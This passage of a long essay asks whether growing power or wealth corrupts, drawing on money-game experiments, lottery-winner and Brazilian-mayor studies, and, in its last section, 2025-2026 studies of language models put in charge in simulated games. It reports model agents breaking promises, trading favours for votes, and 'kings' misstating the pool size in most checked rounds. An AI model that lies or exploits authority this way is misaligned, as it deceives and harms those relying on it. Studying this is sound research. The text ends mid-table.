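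The same choices could come from someone whose scruples never changed. Suppose a leader dislikes breaking the standard and will do it only for a gain of more than 80 points. He turns down 50 points in the first and second stages and takes 150 in the third. An experimenter would record him as corrupted by power, even though he broke the standard only because the gain was larger. The number of followers could also matter. When the leader chooses selfishly, a single follower loses 60 points but three followers lose only 20 each, so a leader who dislikes hurting any one person badly will find the choice easier with three. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to raiding public funds, where each taxpayer loses little.

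The timing gives some support to the better-offer explanation. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated probability of choosing selfishly in all five decisions of a stage was 20 per cent in the first stage, 25 per cent in the second and 39 per cent in the third. The rise when they gained followers was small enough to be chance, but the rise when the 250-point option appeared was not. Among leaders who gained no power, the probability stayed between 13 and 15 per cent.

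In a related experiment, *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) reports that power increases self-interested behaviour both inside and outside the setting in which people hold it. Larger payments in one game can't explain greater selfishness outside it. The paper also reports suggestive evidence that power over others works partly by reducing principled moral reasoning, meaning reasoning from general principles about what is right. If that is correct, part of the effect comes from a change in the person rather than in the payments.

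The distinction matters less for deciding whom to trust than for deciding whether these leaders are cases of proxy pursuit at all. A leader who refuses 50 points and takes 150 is as hard to predict from his early conduct as the proxy-pursuer in the first section, who looks sensible until his limit passes 100. But money was still useful to a student who went home with $98, the most any leader earned. The experiments show leaders violating a standard they had endorsed for how to treat other people, but don't show them accumulating something that no longer does them any good.

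### Personality and power

Bendahan and colleagues had measured the students' personalities some weeks before the second experiment. Students who scored high on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but their selfishness grew about as much as other students' when they gained power. The researchers had expected honest people to resist this effect.

The researchers also measured testosterone in saliva. Power increased selfish choices among leaders with both high and low levels, but in their model the effect was more than twice as large at high levels. Men had over five times as much testosterone as women, so comparing high with low is close to comparing men with women. The researchers adjusted for sex, but with 168 leaders the adjustment may not be enough. Mead (2018) examined whether narcissism links testosterone to the misuse of power. The hypothesis was that power makes people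 with high testosterone feel entitled to more, and that this entitlement leads them to misuse their position.

If the testosterone result holds, the people most likely to gain power may also be the people it changes most. Guinote and Chen (2018), in *Power as Active Self*, note that people who want to dominate are overrepresented at the top of hierarchies, and that high testosterone goes with dominant behaviour. In that case, an experiment on randomly chosen students would underestimate the effect of power on presidents.

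Other experiments have found that power makes some people behave better. In 2001 Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh used a questionnaire about relationships to select students who were either communally oriented, meaning they mainly respond to what others need, or exchange-oriented, meaning they keep track of what they give and receive. To suggest power without mentioning it, the researchers seated some students in a high-status person's chair and others in a lower-status chair. The students then divided work between themselves and absent people. In the high-status chair, exchange-oriented students gave more of the work to the absent people, while communally oriented students took more of it themselves.

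The students differed before the experiment, and power increased the difference, which doesn't fit well with the idea that power reveals everyone to be selfish. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported something similar in 2012 from a survey of working adults and an experiment with students. They measured moral identity, which is how far people regard being moral as part of who they are. According to Sturm and Antonakis's summary, feeling powerful went with more self-interest in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one. DeCelles and colleagues thought this was because people with a weak moral identity became less aware that a moral question was involved.

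It is unclear why moral identity protected people in one study and honesty did not in the other. The traits differ, since someone who rarely cheats may not think of himself as especially moral. The methods differed too. DeCelles and colleagues asked students to remember having power, while Bendahan and colleagues gave participants money to divide. Good intentions may be easier to keep when doing so requires little sacrifice, which is partly why the second experiment is stronger evidence. A study that gave real power to people with measured moral identities would answer the question better than a comparison of these two.

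The kind of power may matter as well as the kind of person. The University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018) describes three studies of people working in organisations in Poland and the United States. Power over other people was associated with more aggression and exploitation, while control over one's own life was associated with less. The participants had not been given their positions at random, so selection could explain some of this. Still, the pattern fits the rulers and the rich fairly well. The income that Carnegie set as his limit in 1868 would mostly have given him control over his own life, but by 1892 his fortune also gave him power over the workers at Homestead.

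### Two theories of what power does

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003 that power frees people from inhibition. They argued that powerful people encounter many rewards and few threats, which activates the behavioural approach system. This system draws attention to rewards, improves mood and loosens restraint. People without power face punishment, which activates an opposing system that makes them watchful and hesitant. In an experiment that illustrates the idea, Adam Galinsky and colleagues left an annoying fan running near participants without making clear whether they were allowed to touch it. Participants in a position of power were more likely to move it.

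Ana Guinote accepts part of this theory but disagrees with its emphasis on rewards. In *How Power Affects People* (2017), she argues that power makes people pursue whatever goal is active, meaning the one that most holds their attention at the time. This goal usually comes from the person's role or lasting inclinations, and less often from a wish for pleasure. Powerful people then attend to what serves the goal and neglect the rest. Guinote and Chen describe several influences competing to direct a person's behaviour at any moment, with the strongest often taking over completely.

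Keltner's theory implies that proxy pursuit should be common among powerful people. Power should make nearly everyone want money, status and admiration more, because these rewards are conspicuous, and it should weaken the fear of punishment that kept some people within their limits. Someone who became more generous with power would be an exception that needs explaining. The theory fits Bukele, who described a change in the rules as an opportunity, but not the protected managers in the takeover study, who had less to fear and mostly used their freedom to avoid trouble.

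On Guinote's account, power leads people to pursue a proxy when their active goal is the proxy rather than the thing it stands for. An executive whose job is to meet a quarterly number will chase it harder as his authority grows. If he attends only to what bears on the number, he is also less likely to notice when it no longer measures what it used to. The product may improve if the same authority goes to someone who thinks all day about whether people can find what they are searching for. This resembles the disagreement between Dischler and Thakur at Google, though the emails can't show how power affected either man. Carnegie had worried in 1868 about his own tendency to pursue a proxy.

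The experiment with the two chairs favours Guinote, because the same power had opposite effects on people with different aims, which the researchers had measured in advance. Keltner could reply that lifting inhibitions also lets existing dispositions show. The experiments with money fit both theories, since money was the obvious reward and, for most students, probably also the obvious goal. Guinote's theory is harder to refute, because almost anything a powerful person does can be explained afterwards as pursuit of some active goal. Only studies that establish the goal beforehand can test it.

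Both theories also have to explain how powerful people see others. Guinote and Chen describe a study in which hotel managers and their subordinates read about simulated job candidates. The managers spent less time than the subordinates on the candidates' individual qualities, as opposed to details that matched ethnic stereotypes. But powerful people do pay attention to others who are useful to their goals. This combination is discouraging when a powerful person pursues a proxy, because a ruler who listens mainly to people who help him stay in office will hear little about whether his staying still does the country any good.

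### Feeling powerful and being powerful

Many experiments on power don't actually give anyone power. Instead, researchers usually ask people to recall and write about an incident in which they had power over someone. A comparison group writes about a time when someone else had power over them, or about something ordinary, such as what they did yesterday. The method is inexpensive, and it assumes that almost everyone has felt powerful at some time and can recover the feeling.

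Sturm and Antonakis object that such results may come from demand effects, which occur when people work out what an experimenter expects and behave accordingly. Someone who has just written an essay about having power can guess that the experiment is about power. If she is then given a hypothetical choice between her own interest and other people's, she may answer as she thinks a powerful person would. People asked to write about yesterday don't get this cue, so the two groups can answer differently even if remembering power has no effect on anyone's values. Adding participants won't solve the problem, because everyone who gets the treatment also gets the cue.

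Checking that the method worked is also hard. Researchers often count references to power in the essays, but this shows only that people wrote what they were told to. Asking them whether they feel powerful reveals the purpose of the experiment. Bendahan and colleagues avoided both problems by describing their three levels of power to a separate group of 90 people, who agreed that a leader with more followers and options had more power.

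Philip Zimbardo's simulated prison at Stanford in 1971 is a famous example of the problem. Zimbardo assigned students by lot to be guards or prisoners, and stopped the experiment after six days because the guards were mistreating the prisoners. According to MacLellan, the students behaved the way they believed real guards and prisoners would. If so, the experiment shows how students imagine prison guards at least as much as it shows the effects of power.

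Sturm and Antonakis recommend giving people real power over real money and telling both groups what counts as appropriate behaviour, so that any pressure to comply affects everyone equally. Bendahan and colleagues did this in their experiments. Antonakis co-wrote that paper, so he is recommending a method he has used himself, but his criticism of the recall method is still convincing. Guinote is less concerned about the choice of method and writes that the various ways of manipulating power generally have similar effects. Sturm and Antonakis argue that similar results would not make the effects of recalled power real.

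Failed replications give some reason to side with them. Galinsky and colleagues found that people who had recalled having power were more likely to write an E on their foreheads so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to everyone else. Other researchers have found that power can make people better at seeing another person's point of view. In 2016, Many Labs 3 repeated ten published psychology experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found almost no effect in an experiment by Galinsky's group on power and perspective-taking. Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap had reported in 2010 that standing in an expansive posture changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated this in 2015 with 200 people, participants said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and risk-taking did not change. Carney later said that she no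 longer believed the effect was real.

Even a reliable difference between people who recall having power and people who recall being under it would be hard to interpret, because either group might have changed. The same gap could appear if feeling powerless makes people cautious and feeling powerful does nothing. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues quantitatively reviewed the powerless side of such comparisons in *Low power individuals in social power research* (2018). Only a change in the powerful group is evidence about what happens to people whose means grow. The results from recall alone, including the experiment on moral identity, therefore deserve much less weight than those from the money games.

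### Small sums and fifteen decisions

The leaders in the second money experiment earned $59 on average. When a leader's power grew, the most he could take in a single decision rose from $3 to $5. Under the checklist, means should grow many times over, so the change in conduct is striking for an increase of only two-thirds. But it would be rash to extend the trend to a fortune or a country. Larger sums are more tempting, but the harm from taking them is also easier to see, and many people who would take two dollars from a fellow student would never take his house.

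The leaders were anonymous and nobody could punish them, which should have made selfishness easier than it often is for people with real power. Pitesa and Thau (2013, reviewed by Sturm and Antonakis) found that powerful people made fewer self-interested decisions when they had to account for how they decided. But the experimenters were recording every choice and had just announced what everyone thought a responsible leader would do, which should have made selfishness harder. A ruler who controls the newspapers and the courts escapes both of these pressures.

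Nearly all the people who divided money or managed workers in these experiments were business students. MacLellan cites older studies in which business students scored higher than working managers on a test of manipulativeness, and in which students of business and economics cooperated less than nurses. Random assignment removes differences between the two groups in an experiment, but it doesn't make either group resemble the rest of the population. Nurses given the same power might have broken their own standard less often, or they might have behaved better to begin with and been changed just as much by power.

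To get closer to ordinary life, Foulk, a management researcher, and his colleagues studied people at their own workplaces. They made participants feel powerful on some days but not on others. On the power days, participants reported treating their co-workers more abusively and felt that others were ruder to them. Sturm and Antonakis's objection may apply here too, since participants were reporting on themselves and were made to feel powerful without gaining any new authority.

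An experimenter can see whether a student gives in to a new temptation, but even a workday is too short to show what that student would come to want after twenty years in power. Carnegie wrote the essay that justified his fortune nineteen years after he had meant to retire. Museveni had ruled for almost two decades when parliament removed the term limit. Mill explained the love of money by gradual association, which would take far longer than fifteen decisions in a single session.

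## Lottery winners in Sweden and mayors in Brazil

The money games assigned power by chance, but the stakes were small, and the best-paid leader earned $98. Lotteries also give people money by chance, and some prizes are large enough to change a life. In Brazil, a rule for sharing out tax revenue gives some mayors far bigger budgets than others whose towns are almost the same size. Economists have used both to study how people behave when their resources grow. Most lottery winners work a little less and spend the money slowly, while mayors with bigger budgets were more corrupt.

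### Work and earnings after a Swedish lottery win

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) compared only lottery players who had the same chance of winning a given amount. Comparing winners with non-winners in general would be misleading, because people who buy more tickets are more likely to win and probably differ from everyone else in other ways too.

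The researchers used three Swedish lotteries. In the first, banks gave savers a chance to win a prize instead of interest. One comparison group is the 1,509 savers who each won exactly one fixed prize in the December 1990 draw, so only luck determined how much each of them won. The second lottery sells monthly subscriptions and gives the proceeds to the Social Democratic Party. The researchers matched each big winner with up to 100 players of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets. In the third, people with a winning scratch card went on a morning television show and drew their prize from a stack of tickets.

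The sample includes about 201,000 players aged 21 to 64, who won roughly $650 million between them. Fewer than one in eleven prizes exceeded $1,400, but almost 1,500 exceeded a million kronor (about $140,000), nearly six years' disposable income for a typical Swede in 2000. Most of the study's evidence comes from comparing winners of these large prizes with winners of small sums.

Winners earned about 1.1 kronor less a year before tax for every 100 kronor they won, so a prize of a million kronor reduced annual earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 per cent of the average. The drop was immediate and lasted more than ten years. It came mostly from working fewer hours, about 1.3 fewer a week for a million kronor. The share of winners in work fell by two percentage points. Cesarini and colleagues found no sign that winners were more likely to change their employer, occupation, industry or place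 of work. Winners' income from self-employment fell.

Some scratch-card winners received the whole prize at once, and others received monthly payments for between 10 and 50 years. Both groups cut back on work in a similar way. If having a large sum in the bank tended to make people reckless, the winners paid at once would have cut back much more sharply at the start. Using a model of saving and work over a lifetime, the researchers estimated that a 20-year-old winner eventually gives up after-tax earnings worth 17 per cent of the prize, and a 60-year-old winner 4 per cent.

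### American winners

Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, examined the tax records of 90,731 working-age Americans who won at least $30,000 in a state lottery between 1999 and 2016. They compared these winners with people who won in later years. Before the win, the two groups' earnings moved in parallel. In the first year after it, the winners' wages were about 10 per cent lower.

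American winners earned about $2.30 less a year for every $100 they won, roughly twice the drop among Swedish winners. Golosov and colleagues found that European estimates stayed well below theirs even when they measured earnings and prizes the same way, and they warn against applying one country's figure to another. Winners in both countries earned less, but it would be unwise to quote either number as a fact about people in general.

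They also spread each prize over the winner's remaining years and estimated how households used the extra income. For each additional dollar a year, a household earned 52 cents less and paid 11 cents less tax on its earnings, which left about 58 cents for extra spending. The poorest quarter of winners earned 31 cents less and the richest quarter 67 cents less. The richest winners therefore gave up the most earnings per dollar in exchange for free time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if having money generally made people want more of it.

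Winners of very large prizes cut their earnings by less per dollar won, but this doesn't necessarily make them an exception, because earnings can't fall below zero. Those who won between $30,000 and $300,000 cut their annual earnings by more than $5.50 per $100 won, and those who won over a million by less than $1. At $5.50 per $100, a million-dollar winner would have to give up $55,000 a year, but the average winner in the sample earned about $35,000.

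In the American records, for each extra $10,000 a year, employed winners became about two percentage points more likely to move to a firm that paid lower wages on average, and less likely by a similar amount to move to one that paid more. Golosov and colleagues interpret this as winners choosing more pleasant jobs. Slightly more winners started businesses, but the increase was limited to businesses earning $15,000 a year or less. Many moved house soon after the win, usually within the same county. This evidence suggests that winners kept their old aims and became less willing to put up with unpleasant work for the pay.

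Carnegie thought large bequests were bad for heirs and would have expected a bigger effect. In *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen tested this on American tax data and found that a single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000. But inheritances are a less reliable test than lotteries, because heirs often know the money is coming and can adjust their working lives in advance, and because families who leave large sums differ from those who leave small ones.

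### Satisfaction with life years later

If people adjust their idea of comfort to whatever they have, a prize should please them only for a while. That would help explain why some rich people never feel they have enough. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) tested this in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* by surveying Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They received 3,362 responses, a rate of 69 per cent. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, so that people would not give the answers they thought were expected of winners, and the researchers published their analysis plan before they received the data.

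An after-tax prize of $100,000 raised overall life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 of a point on the survey's scale from 0 to 10, where the average answer was 7.2. The effect on people's satisfaction with their finances was nearly twice as large in standard deviations and seems to account for most of the rise in overall satisfaction. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could easily have been zero. The gains in satisfaction were as large among people who had won long ago as among more recent winners, so there is little sign that winners' standards rose to match their wealth.

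The gain is tiny, but the winners were still far from the point where more money stops helping. Lindqvist and colleagues point out that well-being tends to rise with the logarithm of income, so each further dollar is worth less to someone who already has more. Their example is a household that expects $1.37 million over the rest of its life and wins $400,000. If well-being follows the logarithm, the last dollar of the prize still adds 77 per cent as much as the first.

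Contrary to popular stories about lottery winners, they did not squander the money either. Earlier work by the same team, which Lindqvist and colleagues summarise, found that large prizes still raised winners' wealth well over a decade later. Winners put a substantial part of the money into financial assets and often preferred safe bonds to shares. Among American winners, income from savings jumped in the first year and then fell slightly, as happens when people save a windfall and gradually spend it. The typical winner's fortune shrinks because he lives on it, whereas the fortunes of the billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge grew faster than they could give them away.

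These are poor candidates for proxy pursuit by the checklist in the first section. Nobody asked the players beforehand how much money would be enough, so they had not endorsed a limit that they could later abandon. Their means also did not grow very much. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that a million kronor raised the average winner's lifetime wealth, including future pay and pension, by 21 per cent. The largest monthly prize, 50,000 kronor for 50 years, has a present value of about 19 million kronor at their 2 per cent discount rate, which would multiply that wealth by five. Carnegie's income, by comparison, ended up at 300 times the limit he had set. The studies do show that ordinary people who receive a few years' income without having sought it behave sensibly, and that having more money does not automatically make people want more and more of it.

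### A budget that jumps with population

Brazil's federal government shares part of its tax revenue with the country's towns through a fund called the Fundo de Participação dos Municípios. The amount depends on the town's population bracket. A town with 10,188 inhabitants has a weight of 0.6 in the formula, while a town in the same state with 10,189 has a weight of 0.8 and receives a third more. The weight rises again to 1.0 at 13,585 inhabitants, and there are further steps above that.

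Towns just below and just above a population threshold should be alike in almost every respect except the size of the payment. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini and colleagues (2013) compared towns near the first seven thresholds to test whether mayors' conduct changed suddenly at exactly the population where the payment changes. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works much like random assignment in a laboratory experiment, because a town with 10,100 people and one with 10,300 differ mainly by chance.

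In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and sending auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. Brollo and colleagues used the audit reports to build two measures of corruption. The broad measure included irregularities that might have been just bad administration, while the narrow one counted only serious violations such as rigged tenders, fraud and favouritism. Both measures were higher where the payments were larger.

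Brollo and colleagues also found that in towns with larger payments, the people who ran against sitting mayors were less educated, and sitting mayors were more likely to be re-elected. They had predicted this from a model of elections in which voters can see roughly what services they receive but not how much money the town had to spend. A mayor with a bigger budget can therefore take some of it for himself and still give voters what they expect. The chance to do so makes the office more attractive, particularly to less able people, who give up less by leaving their ordinary jobs. A mayor who faces weaker opponents then has less reason to be careful.

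This is a less familiar form of the selection effect. In the Brazilian data, increasing the power on offer changed who sought it, within a few years and in towns that were otherwise similar. If more power generally attracts worse candidates, then power will look more corrupting in the real world than it does among students randomly assigned to it, and the difference will be largest where the stakes are highest.

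Part of the result could arise because a bigger budget gives auditors more to examine, and the main measures record whether they found a violation in a town. Suppose each contract has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious irregularity, whoever signs it. Auditors who examine ten contracts will find at least one irregularity in 40 per cent of towns, and those who examine thirteen will find one in 49 per cent, even if the mayors behave no worse. The share of the money that goes missing is a better guide to a mayor's conduct.

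The design also depends on mayors being unable to choose their side of the threshold. They have an obvious reason to try, and Stephan Litschig (2012) found signs that officials had manipulated the population estimates used for these payments in the early 1990s. If well-connected mayors could get their towns counted as slightly larger, they would be overrepresented just above the threshold.

In *The Impact of Intergovernmental Transfers on Education Outcomes and Poverty Reduction*, Litschig and Kevin Morrison (2013) used the same kind of threshold to study payments in the early 1980s. They found that the extra money raised schooling by about 7 per cent and literacy by about 4 percentage points. So mayors with larger budgets did serve the people they governed, even if some of them also stole. A town may still be better off with an extra million when its mayor keeps a tenth of it for himself.

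### Mayors who cannot stand again

The population thresholds changed how much money a mayor controlled. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, 2011) studies what happens when the money stays the same but one of the checks on the mayor is removed. Brazilian mayors may serve at most two terms in a row, so a first-term mayor who wants another term has to face the voters, and a second-term mayor does not. A mayor's legal powers are the same in both terms.

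Ferraz and Finan used audit reports on nearly 500 towns to calculate what share of the audited federal money each mayor had misused. Mayors who could run for re-election misappropriated 27 per cent less than mayors in their last permitted term. The gap was wider in towns where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish the mayor, as one would expect if elections matter most when little else restrains him.

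Second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in other ways. They have won twice, so they are probably better politicians, and they have had four years to learn where there is public money to take. To account for political ability, Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and looked at towns where the sitting mayor had only just won or lost. To account for what mayors learn in office, they compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who already had political experience. The gap in corruption remained in these comparisons.

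The finding shows a drawback of term limits. They stop a president from staying for forty years, as Museveni has, but they also create a last term in which he no longer needs voters to re-elect him. For predicting how people will use power, it matters more that many first-term mayors evidently behaved better than they would have without an election ahead of them. An observer who judged them by their first term would have thought them more honest than they were. The mayors need not have changed between terms, just as the agent in the first section's table does not change when its limit passes 100.

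The number of such mayors is harder to estimate. An average gap of this size could arise because most mayors took a little more, or because a few who had been holding back took much more. The audits found little or no wrongdoing by many last-term mayors, who are comparable to the presidents who left on time.

### What office was worth in India

An elected official who becomes rich in office may have stolen the money or may always have been good at making it. In *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014), Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig distinguished between these explanations by comparing Indian politicians who won a seat with the runners-up. Since 2003, every candidate has had to publish a statement of their assets. When the winner and the runner-up both stood at the next election, each had filed two statements, so the researchers could compare how fast their wealth had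 grown.

Winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than those of runners-up. The result held in very close elections, where a few votes decided which of two similar people got the seat. If a runner-up's assets grew by 10 per cent a year and a winner's by 14, the winner would be about 20 per cent ahead after a five-year term.

Nearly all of this advantage came from politicians who joined the Council of Ministers, which runs the government. Their assets grew 13 to 29 percentage points a year faster than those of candidates who lost. On the same assumption, even the low end of that range would leave a minister with about 75 per cent more wealth than the runner-up at the end of the term. Ordinary legislators have a salary, a title and many acquaintances, but ministers can also grant licences and contracts, and this authority apparently produced the gains.

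Close elections decide who wins a seat almost at random, but party leaders choose the ministers, and they may prefer people who already have good business connections or can raise money for the party. Some of the ministers' advantage may therefore come from the kind of person chosen rather than from the post. The figures also rely on politicians' own declarations, which would leave out hidden bribes, so the true gains may be larger. Politicians who did not run again, perhaps because they had been caught or had made enough money, never filed a second declaration.

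### Spending power and authority over others

A lottery prize gives its winner more choices about his own life, such as working shorter hours, taking a more pleasant job or moving to a better street. If he wastes the money, he bears the loss, and nothing he buys makes it harder for anyone else to stop him. A mayor controls a budget that belongs to other people, and they bear the loss when he takes some of it. The budget also gives him jobs to hand out, contracts to award and residents who depend on his goodwill. He can use it to weaken the restraints on himself, since a well-funded mayor provides better services, wins more votes and attracts weaker opponents.

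This would explain why the winners settled down while officials with more power did worse, and it agrees with the survey evidence that power over other people and control over one's own life go with different conduct. But the two sets of studies measured different things. Tax records show how much a winner earns, not whether he has started to bully people, and the economists had no equivalent of corruption to look for because the prize money belonged to the winners. The Swedish survey comes closest to measuring how winners treated others. It asked about satisfaction with friends and relatives, and prizes made no clear difference to either, but a winner who treated his friends badly might still be satisfied with them.

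One result from Sweden does show money giving one person power over another, on a very small scale. Married winners cut their annual earnings by 0.98 kronor for every 100 won, and their spouses cut theirs by 0.52. If couples pooled their money and decided together, it should not matter which of them had held the ticket. The difference between spouses was larger in the two lotteries where ownership of the ticket was clearest, and it persisted when both had taken part in the same draw. Cesarini and colleagues think winners gain bargaining power because they control the money as long as the marriage lasts. The winners used that power to take more of the extra leisure for themselves, though their spouses still gained some.

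The people in these studies also gained their money or power in different ways. Lottery players bought a ticket, while every mayor and legislator had campaigned for office. Even where chance determined the size of a budget or the result of a close race, it did so among people who wanted power enough to seek it. A cleaner comparison would need officials chosen by lot from the whole population and given real budgets, and none of these studies included such officials.

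The lottery studies also have the least data on very large wins, which are the most interesting cases. Only eight people who answered the Swedish survey had won more than $1 million, and about 1 per cent of the American winners had won more than about $2.8 million before tax. Too few people win a billion dollars to study statistically. A fortune of that size also brings companies, employees and access to politicians, so its owner gains authority over others whether or not he sought it.

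## Language models given authority or greater capability

Researchers can simulate giving a language model power, then change one rule and run the simulation again. They could not do this with randomly chosen people put in charge of a real country. Language models are AI systems trained on very large amounts of human text. They respond to written instructions, called prompts, which can tell a model that it is a manager or a king. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 used prompts to give models roles like these. Other researchers have treated capability itself as the kind of power that grows, and asked what happens to an imperfect goal as a system gets better at pursuing it.

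### Managers, workers and elections

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Hierarchical Game, in which five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and privately decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it gives. If all five give everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. An agent that keeps its 20 while the other four give all of theirs ends with 45.6.

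In most versions, one agent is also the manager. It sees what each agent gave, while the workers see only the total. It can also spend tokens to punish or reward individuals, and each token it spends on punishment removes three from the target. The six models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, and the prompt told them to "maximize your own total earnings".

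With no manager and no messages, groups of Claude or GPT-4o agents gave something in nearly every round, while Grok gave something 16 per cent of the time and Qwen never did. With a manager, Grok gave every time and Qwen between 56 and 76 per cent of the time. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to the manager's power to punish, but agents in the versions with a manager could also message each other. Messages alone raised Grok to 95 per cent, so punishment can explain very little of Grok's increase.

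The results are also noisy. The researchers ran the version without managers or messages in two experiments. Gemini contributed 96 per cent of the time in one and 55.5 per cent in the other, while DeepSeek's rates were 64 and 97 per cent. Each setting had at most five trials, and the paper gives no measure of how much they varied.

Seyedin and colleagues report that Qwen broke 13.3 per cent of its promises about what it would give, about ten times the rate of any other model. A manager got Qwen to give more but did not stop it from breaking promises. When agents could not tell who had punished them, the rate of broken promises rose from zero to 2.4 per cent for GPT-4o and to 4.3 per cent for Grok. These increases are only suggestive because the data are noisy.

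The agents voted for a manager every five rounds. In single-model groups, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections. Mixed-model groups replaced their manager in 4 of 48 elections, with the position alternating between Claude and Grok. Although this resembles Museveni's record, it is better evidence about the voters than about the managers. Agents split their votes among several candidates and the manager could vote for itself, so it often needed only a little support to win. The managers also had no term limit to break, and none had said beforehand how long it would stay.

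The experiment on pay is more informative about the agents' goals. When the manager earned five extra tokens a round, more agents privately offered favours in exchange for votes.

| Model | Private offers per 100 agent-rounds, no salary | With salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The paper's discussion says that five of the six models begin trading favours once the job pays, but Claude and Qwen were already doing so, so only three started then. Some of the offers were close to ordinary campaigning. In one, a Claude agent asked for a vote and promised to reward agents that cooperate. When the job cost its holder three tokens a round, agents made fewer offers. Agents that sought the office more when it paid than when it cost them tokens were treating it as a means to earnings,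 as their instructions implied. This is the kind of motive Hobbes described, and the study contains no sign of the kind Mill described, wanting power for its own sake.

### Bosses and kings

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) increased one agent's power in steps. Four copies of the same model share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each round, ordinary members can take up to $30 each. Whatever remains doubles, up to a ceiling of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent's payoff for a round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind.

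Suppose three peasants take $12 each, leaving $84, and a king then decides. If he takes $24, he earns $8 + $15 = $23, and the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. If he takes everything, he earns $28 and the game ends. If the peasants keep taking $12 each, a king who takes $24 every round until the last and then takes everything earns $281 in total. Taking everything at the start is therefore a bad decision even for a completely selfish king.

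Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each game per model.

| Game | What the strongest agent may do | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | The same as everyone else | 52 |
| Boss | Move last, seeing what others took, but take at most $30 | 36 |
| King | Move last and take any amount that is left | 15 |
| King who makes announcements | As above, and first tell the peasants how large the pool is | 7 |

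Six models kept the pool alive in every run with a boss, a leader who could take only a limited amount each round. With a king, who had no such cap, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash still succeeded every time and DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded in three runs of five, but GPT-5, Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 failed every time. Good results under a capped leader were therefore a poor guide to results under an uncapped one. GPT-5's bosses took about $30 in every round, the most the rules allowed, so the cap was at least partly responsible for the pool's survival in those runs.

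The king's subjects sometimes overused the shared resource too. When GPT-5 played workers under a boss, they took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 8 per cent of their decisions, compared with 64 per cent when it played peasants under a king. As peasants, GPT-5 often wrote in its reasoning that restraint was pointless because the king could take everything anyway. An unchecked ruler can therefore ruin a shared resource partly because others take more when they expect him to drain it.

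Language models playing a king who could announce the size of the pool gave a false figure, usually too low, in 108 of the 115 rounds that Borah checked. In the six models that Borah tested statistically, these lies increased the king's share but did not make the pool collapse detectably sooner.

Most of these failures did not come from ignorance of the rules. In separate tests, six models chose between taking the maximum now and following a sustainable plan that would earn more in total, and each chose correctly at least 92 per cent of the time. In another test, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified a sustainable share in all 50 questions. Yet as king, it took an average of $72.60 in the first round and usually ended the game there. In one written explanation, it said it was maximising its payoff, but it was maximising only that round's payoff.

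This result comes closer to proxy pursuit than any other in these studies. Maximizing one month's payoff is compatible with high total earnings when an agent can take only a little, but not when it can take everything. GPT-4o-mini's test answers also resemble the Swiss students' statements about what a responsible leader should do. But the model answers each prompt without memory of the others, so the instance playing the king had not given those answers and had no earlier commitment to break. The prompt may also have contributed to the mistake, because it gave a formula for the payoff "this month" but none for the whole game.

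Borah based the design on a 2011 experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which 19 human kings took an average of $18.16. GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 in their first round, which Borah calls the closest match to human behaviour. But the human kings played only once and had no future rounds to protect, while GPT-4o had eleven more. GPT-4o's last round is a fairer comparison, and its king took about $75 in that round. By that measure GPT-4o was much greedier than the people, and it had held back earlier to keep the pool productive until the end.

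The 55 runs of each game also provide less evidence than 55 independent runs would, because Borah set the models to choose their most likely response every time. For some models, all five runs produced the same total payoff. When he reran two models with more randomness, the king still did more damage than equal citizens.

### Simulated governments

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) divided power across a government, whereas the kings in Borah's study each ruled alone. Between 21 and 28 agents played institutions such as a treasury, a central bank, a parliament and courts, under three sets of rules labelled communist, socialist and US federal. The labels describe simplified templates, and the results are not evidence about real countries. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored each segment of the transcripts for corruption.

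The researchers conclude that the rules matter more than the choice of model, except for models so prone to corruption that they fail under any rules. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the judge found at least one clear case of bribery, theft, fraud, favouritism or a similar abuse. Each percentage is based on 8 to 12 runs.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
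| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70 | 50 | 60 |
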